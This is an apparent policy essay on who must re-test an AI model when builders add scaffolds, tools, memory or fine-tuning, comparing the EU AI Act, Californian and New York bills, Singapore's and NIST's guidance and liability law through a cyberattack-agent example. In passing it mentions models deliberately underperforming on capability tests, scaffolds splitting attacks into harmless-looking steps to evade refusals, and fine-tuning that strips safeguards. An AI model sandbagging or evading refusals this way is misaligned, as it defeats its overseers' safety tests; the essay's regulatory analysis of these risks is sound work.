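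The rival builder does no training, so its *m* is zero and can't exceed a third of *C*. This would be true even if its scaffold had brought the model to 90%, because running an agent isn't training, however much computation it takes. The builder would add to *m* only if it saved the agent's successful attacks and trained the model on them. For models with systemic risk, the count would then include the computation that generated this private data, even for attempts the builder threw away. Computation for evaluations and red-teaming doesn't count, so a builder can re-test as much as it likes without moving closer to the threshold.

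The Commission's reason for the rule is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. That is a good reason, but it also applies to the builder's private library of exploits, which the provider couldn't foresee either. The provider can easily foresee a browser or a memory file. A rule based directly on foreseeability would therefore make the provider re-test the model with common tools and the builder re-test it with unusual ones, whereas the compute rule leaves the provider responsible for both.

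Hacker and Holweg make a related objection in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. Some modifications are unrelated to training compute, such as system prompts, filters, and retrieval, in which a model looks things up in documents before answering. Even a small amount of training can also change a model's behaviour a great deal.

It can also be unclear who has modified a model, because many developers let customers fine-tune one through an online interface without handing over the weights. According to a footnote in the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases, so the original provider might count as the one making the change. If so, the result is still the same model, and the original provider's duties continue.

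The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. They could still be read to mean that a small modification counts if it changes capabilities significantly. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines makes that reading harder to defend, because it repeats the one-third rule and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission has reserved the right to revise the rule as technology and the market change.

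### Tools as evidence of systemic risk

Tools do matter elsewhere in the Act. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the number of business users and the results of evaluations. Under evaluations, the annex mentions the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

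A provider whose model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission strongly advises such a provider to report anything that bears on the model's capabilities, including the tools and context length it expects people to use. If the Commission grants the exemption, the provider must notify it again when any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that won its exemption by predicting that people would use the model without tools would probably have to notify the Commission again once builders were selling the model with a browser and long-term memory.

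Under these rules, unlike the one-third rule, a new tool is a reason to look at the model again. But the duty falls on the original provider each time, and nothing in Annex XIII makes a builder the model's provider. The annex changes nothing in the running example, because the model's training compute is already far above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Substantial modification of a system

The builder already counts as the provider of its agent, because the Act distinguishes the provider of a system from the provider of the model inside it. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company doesn't take on the duties for general-purpose models merely by building such a model into a product. Separate rules determine when someone who changes a finished system must have it assessed again.

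Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that this assessment didn't foresee or plan. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Article 25(1) makes another party the provider if it does any of the following:

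- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

In every case the result is a high-risk system. If the security-testing agent isn't high-risk, anyone can add tools to it without becoming the provider of a new system under these provisions.

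The utility's agent probably isn't a high-risk system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, among the high-risk uses, but recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. If the utility let the same agent regulate water pressure, the agent would have a safety function and the utility would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent's score on the attack tasks would still be 47%.

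How a builder describes its product can also affect whether the system counts as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A builder that advertised "an assistant for running your utility" could therefore end up with a high-risk system, though the same software might not be high-risk if it were advertised for narrower uses.

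### What the CERRE cases show about agents

Schnurr (2026) works through several borderline cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one, a retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate it. He finds it harder to classify two other changes, in which the retailer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist or the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

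He wants the Commission's guidelines to list the technical changes that can affect compliance. His list for the system level includes external tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. Under this approach, a scaffold could be a substantial modification of a high-risk system, although it can never pass the compute threshold for models.

The scope of a provider's first assessment can affect whether a later change counts as a new model or system. If the assessment covers systems with added tools, connecting a tool later isn't an unforeseen change. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, because a broader assessment requires more work from the provider at the start but leaves less re-assessment to its customers. Providers face the same choice when they decide which scaffolds to include in the set *S* in a capability claim.

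General-purpose systems have no such starting point. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company uses a chat product to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the product's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the product technically. But suppose the chat product's provider adds tools, planning and reasoning that let the product act with much less supervision. If the product is then connected to a company's files and email, it might compare job candidates as a step in a larger task, even though nobody decided to use it for recruitment.

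Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purpose suits such agents badly because it presupposes that somebody chose the new purpose. The rule on substantial modification doesn't help either, because nobody assessed the original chat product as a high-risk system, so there is no baseline for judging whether the new features were unforeseen. A published list of the tested conditions could replace that missing baseline.

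None of this applies yet, even to high-risk systems. Under the postponed timetable, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The builder of an older high-risk agent would therefore have a reason to leave the agent's design alone, or to describe a new scaffold as a minor update.

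The Commission has so far given little guidance on telling the two apart. Its draft classification guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 July 2026, concern which systems are high-risk. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitration institutions warned the Commission that it risked imposing duties on the wrong parties. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

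### American definitions

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have left responsibility with the original developer. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and their "derivatives", including "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software". A scaffold is other software, so the rival's agent would have been a derivative. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the agent from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

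Unmodified copies and lightly fine-tuned ones were also derivatives. Responsibility would have moved to a company only if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million, which would have made it the developer of a new covered model. The EU's threshold for the model in the running example is more than five times higher.

SB 53, which California passed a year later, doesn't have this broad definition. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the developer's "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company is a frontier developer only if it uses that much computation itself, so neither the rival builder nor a light fine-tuner qualifies.

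SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The drafters therefore expected builders to add scaffolds, but the duty to report arises when the developer releases the model, not when a builder adds something to it.

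New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, the definition of a frontier model also covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if this cost more than $5 million. Under the EU guidelines, the computation counted for a distilled model need not include the computation used to train the original. The June version also called for large developers to test whether somebody could make the model more dangerous by combining it with other software or running it with more computation, which is close to worst-case testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so a builder's position should be much the same in both states.

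SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to that harm. If an agent broke into the water company by choosing a ready-made exploit from the builder's library, the provider could blame the library. The builder would reply that nobody had broken in with the library alone. Testing the attack with and without the model would help settle this, but only after the harm had happened.

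### Four changes compared

The differences are easier to see if the first builder, whose agent scores 32%, makes one change at a time.

A company might start by adding a browser to its agent. This takes no training and doesn't change the agent's purpose. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, a browser was one of the main reasons the modified model scored better on biology. In a cyberattack, the browser could let the agent look up a published weakness that the model couldn't supply on its own.

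Adding long-term memory takes no training either, and may improve capabilities more, as GPT-6 Astra's gain of about 37 points on puzzle games suggests. Hacker and Holweg normally regard adding a memory module as an insubstantial change, unless the module is designed to produce harmful or misleading output. A security builder's change would therefore count as insubstantial if it added memory for honest reasons, even if the memory also helped the agent keep track of a long intrusion.

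Running many copies together is the hardest case to fit into any of the rules, because each copy is still the original model. Schnurr describes a similar difficulty in a hospital where the risk score from one AI system sets the alarm thresholds of another. A planned update to the first system can make the second perform worse even though nobody has changed the second. He finds it unclear where the modification would have occurred and who should be responsible for it.

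Counting the computation that an agent uses while running wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model process ten million tokens each. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the one-third threshold. Running a model takes so much less computation than training it that no plausible agent would reach a threshold set as a share of training compute.

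Light fine-tuning is the only one of the four changes that alters the weights, but it uses far less compute than any of the thresholds. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning caused "emergent misalignment", an unexpected change for the worse in the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing requests, as OpenAI did on purpose with gpt-oss. In such a case, the attack score might hardly change even though the model has lost a safeguard the provider relied on.

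| Trigger | Which of the four changes it covers | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| One third of training compute (EU) | None | The original provider keeps its duties |
| Substantial modification (EU) | Any of them, if the system is high-risk and the assessment didn't foresee the change | Whoever makes the change |
| Changed purpose (EU) | None of them by itself | Whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose |
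| Derivative (SB 1047, vetoed) | All of them | The original developer |
| "Substantially modified version" (SB 53) | Depends on the developer's own criteria, and only for versions it deploys itself | The developer |
| Measured capability | Whichever raises the score enough | Depends on the rule |

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, but it is the worst guide to what a scaffold does. Purpose is a reasonable guide to harms that depend on how people use the system, such as unfair hiring, but a poor guide to misuse, because attackers ignore the stated purpose. SB 1047's definition covers all four changes but doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, so it would have counted even a spell-checker built on the model as a derivative.

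### Why a capability trigger is circular

An alternative is to require a new assessment whenever a change makes the system much more capable, but a builder could not tell whether this rule applied without doing the testing it is meant to trigger. In the earlier notation, where *b* is the provider's best score and *s′* is the new scaffold, the rule would apply when *p(M, s′)* exceeds *b* by some fixed number of points or reaches the danger level, *t*. Nobody knows *p(M, s′)* until somebody has tested the model in the new scaffold.

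Such a rule cannot require the rival to run the first test, but it can still be useful once someone has run one. If an outside laboratory finds that the rival's agent scores 47%, the result can determine who has to add safeguards or pay for further tests.

Parts of the existing law have the same problem. The Commission's underlying standard for modified models is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, for which it uses training compute as a stand-in. Under Article 3(23), a company has to know whether a change affects compliance, and for requirements such as accuracy and robustness it may also need a test to find out.

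Hacker and Holweg discuss a way around this: presuming that every fine-tuned model is substantially modified until an evaluation shows that its risks are materially unchanged. If the presumption were extended to scaffolds, it would remove the circularity, because the change itself would trigger the test. They reject the presumption as too burdensome for smaller companies. Their own proposal keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning", in which the company thinks through what could go wrong before it measures anything. If this reveals a major risk, the company becomes a provider however little computation it used. In their example, a system that retrieves documents from an atomic oversight agency would be likely to count as substantially modified, unlike one that retrieves them from an ordinary company archive.

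Such a scan would probably flag the builder's exploit library, since its criminal uses are easy to imagine. But it wouldn't distinguish between the two agents that have nearly identical feature lists and score 32% and 47%. It also depends on how much misuse the company can imagine, and the company would rather not become a provider.

A short screening test would be more objective. For example, every builder whose agent can execute code could be required to run fifty attack tasks, and to arrange a full assessment if the agent solves at least 40% of them. The rival's agent, with a true success rate of 47%, would avoid a full assessment by chance about one time in eight. With a 30% threshold, this would happen less than one time in a hundred, but the first builder's agent, which is below the danger level at 32%, would have to undergo a full assessment about two times in three. More tasks would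 reduce both kinds of error but cost every builder more.

The screen also has to compare each new version with the original assessment, not just with the previous version. If the first builder adds a browser, memory and a second copy of the model in separate updates, and each adds three points, its agent's score rises from 32% to 41% and crosses the danger level without any large jump. Schnurr suggests periodic reassessments to check whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to the compliance burden. The builder would usually have to keep the old scores, since the provider may not know about the updates.

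## Duties on agent builders and deployers

The EU's compute threshold doesn't make the rival builder in the running example responsible for the model, but lawmakers could still, with good reason, require builders to test their own agents. The builder knows its scaffold, whereas the provider has to guess at it or wait to be told. The builder also chooses the tools, so it can remove one that proves dangerous, and it can postpone the launch until the tests are finished. It earns money from the added capability, so it seems fair for it to pay to find out what else that capability can do.

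However, knowing the scaffold isn't enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped fund, describes how knowledge of risk is split along the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use the models. The companies that customise the models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. End users understand their own use best but may not know about failures that others up the chain have already found. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

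### What builders lack

Builders normally get the model with its safeguards on. It may therefore refuse to attack a practice target, and a refusal counts as a failed task. Suppose a builder runs 100 attack tasks, and the model refuses 30 and solves 28 of the other 70. The score is 28%, well below the danger level of 40%. But an attacker who got around the refusals might solve anywhere from none to all of those 30 tasks, so the true score could be between 28% and 58%. Providers avoid this problem by testing a version that almost never refuses, but they have good reason not to give that version to every customer.

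The builder also lacks good test tasks. Providers keep many of theirs private so that the answers don't end up in training data, and tasks about biological weapons can contain information that nobody should circulate. A new model may have already seen the solutions to public capture-the-flag exercises. The builder also needs human results for comparison, because it can't tell whether a score of 32% is alarming without knowing how apprentices do on the same exercises.

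Finding specialist staff is less of a problem for the security company in the running example than for other companies, because it employs people who can recognise a serious attack. A company whose agent orders laboratory supplies probably employs nobody who can judge a test about biological weapons, even though its agent might be more useful for making them.

Builders may also need permission to run the tests. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that providers' terms forbid attempts to circumvent safety features. A builder that tested its agent thoroughly could therefore breach its contract and lose access to the model. They add that a "downstream developer", their term for anyone who fine-tunes, scaffolds or otherwise modifies another company's model, may weaken a safeguard without noticing because it has only partial knowledge of how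 the model was made.

### What the builder in the example could check

The cheapest check is to compare the agent with the provider's tested conditions, if the provider has published them.

The builder could also run a public set of exercises twice, once in a simple scaffold, *s₀*, and once in its own, *s′*. The difference, *p(M, s′)* − *p(M, s₀)*, is the gain from its scaffold. If the gain were 25 points, the builder would know that it had changed something important, but not whether the result was dangerous, because that depends on the provider's margin. If the simple scaffold is weaker than the provider's best one, the gain will also overstate how much of the margin the builder has used up. The provider could solve both problems by publishing its best score on one public test, the scaffold it used and the score it would consider dangerous.

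Refusals complicate this comparison too, but they can also inform the builder. If the model refuses 30 tasks in the simple scaffold and only 5 in the builder's, the builder's scaffold may be breaking attacks into steps that look harmless. The provider would want to know this even if the capability score hadn't changed.

The builder can then remove its tools one at a time. If the rival's score fell from 47% to 30% without the exploit library, the library would be the obvious part to restrict or have an outside expert examine. The provider can't run this test without the builder's code.

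The builder usually can't fine-tune the model on correct demonstrations of an attack, the check that Clymer and colleagues trust most, and is unlikely to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests. Its tests can therefore reveal warning signs but can't establish that the agent is safe. The builder could reasonably be required to run a simple screen before launch and send worrying results to the provider or an outside laboratory, which could complete the evaluation.

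### What the AI Act makes companies tell each other

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may protect trade secrets. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

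Annex XII's minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, how it can interact with outside software, its maximum input size, and information about its training data. The list is useful for getting an agent to work, but it doesn't include the scaffolds, tools or budgets used in the provider's dangerous-capability tests.

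Annex XI already requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe their evaluation methods and results in detail, along with any adversarial testing, but that documentation is for the AI Office, not for builders.

A builder could argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how the provider tested for them. The Code of Practice gives this argument some support, because its transparency chapter commits signatories to provide further information that builders request and need for such an understanding, normally within 14 days. Builders can also complain to the AI Office if they think a provider has broken the rules. The builder in the example should therefore ask the provider which conditions it tested, though the provider may reply that they are confidential.

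Article 25(4) goes further, but only for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The security-testing agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case its builder can't insist on such an agreement.

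| What a builder needs for re-testing | On the Annex XII list? | In an Article 25(4) agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside software the model can work with | Yes | Yes, where needed for compliance |
| Maximum input size | Yes | Yes, where needed for compliance |
| Scaffolds, tools and budgets in the provider's tests | No | Only if needed for compliance |
| The provider's best score and danger level | No | Only if needed for compliance |
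| A version with fewer safeguards, for testing | No | Only if needed for compliance |

The EU's recent amendments to the AI Act come closer to what builders need. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended Article 25(2) applies when someone changes an AI system's purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably do so, since it takes little effort.

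None of these provisions requires the builder to tell the model's provider about a new scaffold. Providers must by law pass information about the model downstream, but they learn about the agent only if a contract requires disclosure, they look for the information themselves, or somebody volunteers it.

### How many builders publish tests of their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the companies behind 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers chose the agents from 95 candidates because they could act with little supervision, were available to the public, and either came from a prominent company or attracted a lot of interest. Twelve were chat products with tools, 5 were browser agents and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers looked for 45 kinds of information about each agent in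 documents, websites and demonstrations, but didn't test the agents themselves. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies commented in substance.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a published report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. All four, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, come from companies that also develop the model. No company that built its agent on somebody else's model had published one. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Nine had published scores on capability benchmarks, so some companies will publish tests when the results help sell the product.

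HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents on OpenAI's models, is a typical case. HubSpot reports that an outside firm did penetration testing, but gives no method or results. The results would not show whether Breeze could help someone break into other systems, because penetration testing only checks whether someone can break into Breeze itself.

The Index doesn't prove that builders aren't testing, because it relied on public information and companies may keep their results private. It also excluded agents built for a single field, so the security-testing agent wouldn't have qualified. But a deployer choosing an agent can't see private results either. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers, because some behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools and memory.

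### What deployers can do

The utility decides which parts of its network the agent may reach, and whether to give it passwords and a map of the network. It can also switch on extensions. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, so a deployer may be able to add a tool without writing code.

Permissions mostly affect how much damage the agent can do with the skills it has. Data and extensions can also reduce the skill it needs. For example, an agent that already has an administrator's password doesn't have to find a way to steal one. The utility can therefore undermine an inability claim just as the builder can. But requiring the utility to run capability tests would be unreasonable, because it has even less access to the model than the builder, and thousands of deployers would be testing nearly the same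 product.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and monitor how the system works. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also report serious incidents, which include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

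These duties will apply to the utility's security agent only if it becomes high-risk, for instance by regulating water pressure, and not before December 2027. The reports also go to the system's provider, here the builder, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to the model's provider.

Article 26 is also too narrow for checking claims that a model can't do something, because it's concerned with risks and incidents. Suppose that during an authorised test, the agent combines three small flaws to get from the office network to the pump controls, which neither the builder nor the provider thought it could do. The utility fixes the flaws. Nothing has gone wrong, so nobody has an obvious duty to report the result, even though it is better evidence against the provider's claim than most laboratory tests could produce. Builders could ask their customers to report surprising successes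 as well as failures.

Deployers can monitor an agent only if they can see what it's doing. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a three-day workshop with 30 experts in Valencia, argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. An agent's supervisor may see only its final output, while the logs of the decisive step belong to another company. In the Index, 12 of 30 agents offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice that they had reached their limit. Four had no documented way to stop them. So a monitoring duty for deployers only makes sense if builders have to provide usable logs and a way to stop the agent.

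Monitoring also has to allow for an attacker inside the deployer's organisation. The disgruntled engineer in the example may be the person who reads the agent's logs, so the utility would need to keep a copy he can't edit and have somebody else check which addresses the agent contacts.

### Agents that users assemble themselves

Sometimes no company sells the finished agent. An employee of a utility might download an open-source scaffold such as OpenClaw, pay for access to a model, and add extensions written by strangers. If the employee does this for the utility and the utility puts the agent into service under its own name, the utility is both the provider and the deployer under the AI Act. Someone who assembles the same agent for purely personal use isn't a deployer. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or are subject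 to its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots.

The utility may not know it has an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations already contain agents that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge, though they cite no survey. Where this is true, a duty to test or monitor will achieve little until the organisation finds out which agents its staff are running.

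In these cases the model's provider is often best placed to do the testing. It can download a popular open-source scaffold, add the most common extensions and run its usual tests, though it can't do this for a scaffold the builder keeps secret. If the provider hosts the model, its logs can help it choose which extensions to test. Rare combinations of extensions will still go untested.

Jenkins and colleagues list open research questions, including who monitors an agent for gradual changes after release, what evidence justifies recertifying it, and how oversight duties change when somebody connects it to new tools.

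### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore puts most of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys an agent. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's 22 January announcement, calls the framework the first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary. It covers organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them, and both remain legally accountable for their agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, is now at version 1.5.

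Under the framework, the organisation first assesses and limits the risks, for instance by restricting what the agent can reach. The other steps concern human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that users should at least learn what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the May changes, which added case studies and advice on third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

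The framework also recommends testing agents before deployment, but mainly for reliability, meaning whether they complete their tasks, comply with policies and call the right tools. A utility could follow this advice carefully and still not find out that its agent had become capable of attacking other utilities.

In the United States, draft guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are also voluntary, but they focus instead on the developers of powerful models. Under *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, make sure it is under control before release, and respond to evidence of misuse afterwards. The second draft, from January 2025, added guidance for others in the supply chain but still leaves most of the work to developers.

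NIST's draft and Singapore's framework hardly contradict each other, because they deal with different risks. The draft makes the developer responsible for estimating what misusers could do with the model, while the framework makes the deployer responsible for keeping its own agent within limits. A company could follow both, but neither clearly requires the builder of a commercial agent to repeat the dangerous-capability tests with its own scaffold.

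### Liability instead of a testing duty

Lawmakers could also leave testing to the companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

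If the attack on the neighbouring water company made a resident ill, the resident could claim against the builder as the manufacturer of the agent. The resident could also claim against the provider as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the agent defective. The water company couldn't claim under the Directive for its ruined pumps, because the Directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would have to rely on other national law.

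A court might not find the agent defective, because it did what its user wanted. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because somebody stabs a neighbour with it. But as Blycha and colleagues note, the Directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to acquire new features after sale. The resident could argue that a security agent should at least refuse to attack networks that its customer doesn't own.

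If the court did find a defect, the provider and the builder would probably blame each other. A component's manufacturer isn't liable for a defect attributable to the design of the product that contains it, so the provider would argue that the scaffold caused the defect. Experts might then have to test the model with and without the scaffold.

Under the Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as the manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and increases the risk or creates a new hazard. This test depends on risk rather than training compute, so adding an exploit library to a finished agent could meet it. If the builder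 authorised the addition, for instance by offering the library in its own extension shop, the builder remains liable because the change is within its control.

Builders gain little under the Directive by avoiding tests. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because it didn't look. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. The second ground doesn't help the resident much, because no law requires the builder to run dangerous-capability tests. A testing duty would make liability easier to enforce, so the two work better together than as substitutes.

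In the United States, the component-parts doctrine limits the liability of suppliers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a component's supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product. If they apply the doctrine to models, a provider that sells the same general-purpose model to everyone will usually avoid liability, and the builder will be liable for defects its scaffold introduces.

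This could discourage providers from helping with re-testing. A provider that runs the builder's agent through its private tests and suggests changes might worry that this counts as participating in the integration. According to the Restatement's commentary, giving technical advice about a component isn't enough by itself to create liability, but a cautious legal department might still prefer that the provider only send the builder a document.

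Claimants in the United States and Canada have brought cases against companies at different points in the AI supply chain. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and an American court that allowed a claim against Workday, which sold screening software to employers. They also describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in which the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. None of these cases decides who should have re-tested a model in a customer's scaffold.

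Williams and colleagues expect liability law to help, partly because it can cover risks that regulators didn't anticipate, but they doubt it's sufficient. Liability law develops slowly, and an injured party may struggle to prove that a company took too little care when the company has nearly all the information.

### Whether to regulate builders directly

Williams and colleagues see three main advantages in direct rules. A regulator could act directly against a dangerous modification instead of waiting for the provider to act. Well-meaning builders would know what to do. With even a light requirement, such as registration, the authorities would know who is modifying which models. Rules that cover only providers can also encourage evasion, since a provider could set up a subsidiary to make changes that the provider is not allowed to make.

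The main argument against direct rules is the number of companies involved. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. If thousands of builders had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write them well or enough officials to read them. Builders might also be unable to find the risks without better access to the model, as the 30 refused tasks suggest.

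They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance, under which a builder that suspects it has increased the risk would carry out an assessment, possibly with the provider. Providers would supply or recommend tests for modified models. Governments that regulate providers should require them to consider how others might modify the model. Governments should also monitor harm from modified models and be prepared to introduce targeted duties for builders that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The case for such duties would be stronger if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures.

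When harms are small and frequent, evidence of past harm is a good guide to whether rules are needed. It's less useful for inability claims, which concern rare and very large harms, because the first clear evidence might be a disaster. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, but they say it's hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

The duties they sketch for later are fairly narrow. A builder would be covered only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe the result could pose an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the provider and a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields. The builder would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added effective protections.

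The rival builder would probably be covered. It hasn't changed the safeguards, but it knows how much better its scaffold makes the model at finding weaknesses, because it measures this for its customers. Finding weaknesses is most of what an attacker needs. The builder of the laboratory agent measures how reliably it orders supplies and might have no reason to suspect anything. Its duty would begin only if the provider had warned it about the kind of scaffold it was using.

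Williams and colleagues suggest that a builder could meet its duty by showing that its changes don't materially affect the provider's safety case. This would take much less work than writing a new one, and it would suit a company that only adds a calendar or a calculator. But the builder has to know which scaffolds, tools and budgets the safety case covers, and Annex XII doesn't require the provider to disclose this.

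## Restricting use instead of re-testing

A provider can avoid much of this disclosure and testing by forbidding whatever it hasn't tested. Suppose the provider in the running example tested its model without memory between sessions and without an exploit library. Its terms could forbid builders from adding either. If every customer complied, nobody would have to test the model with either one.

But a rule about how people may use a model doesn't change what the model can do. The rival builder's agent can still solve 47% of the attack tasks after the provider bans its exploit library. For an inability claim, a banned scaffold stays in the set *S* as long as someone could realistically use it anyway. A ban can instead support the claim that releasing the model is safe because few people will use the dangerous scaffold and the provider will stop most of those who try. This is a control argument,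 and its strength depends on how well the provider enforces the ban.

Some invented numbers show why the provider still needs to know the capability. Let *N* be the number of people who would like to attack something with the model, *d* the share whom the ban deters, *e* the share of the rest whom the provider stops in time, and *p* the success rate of those who get through. The expected number of successful attacks is:

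*N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *e*) × *p*

If 100 people are tempted, the ban deters 60 and the provider stops 30 of the other 40, then 10 get through. At a success rate of 22%, about two of them succeed. At 47%, nearly five do, although the ban and its enforcement haven't changed. To bring the number back to two, the provider would have to stop about 35 of the 40. A provider that relies on restrictions must either measure what new scaffolds add or assume the worst and enforce its rules strictly enough to cover it.

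### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

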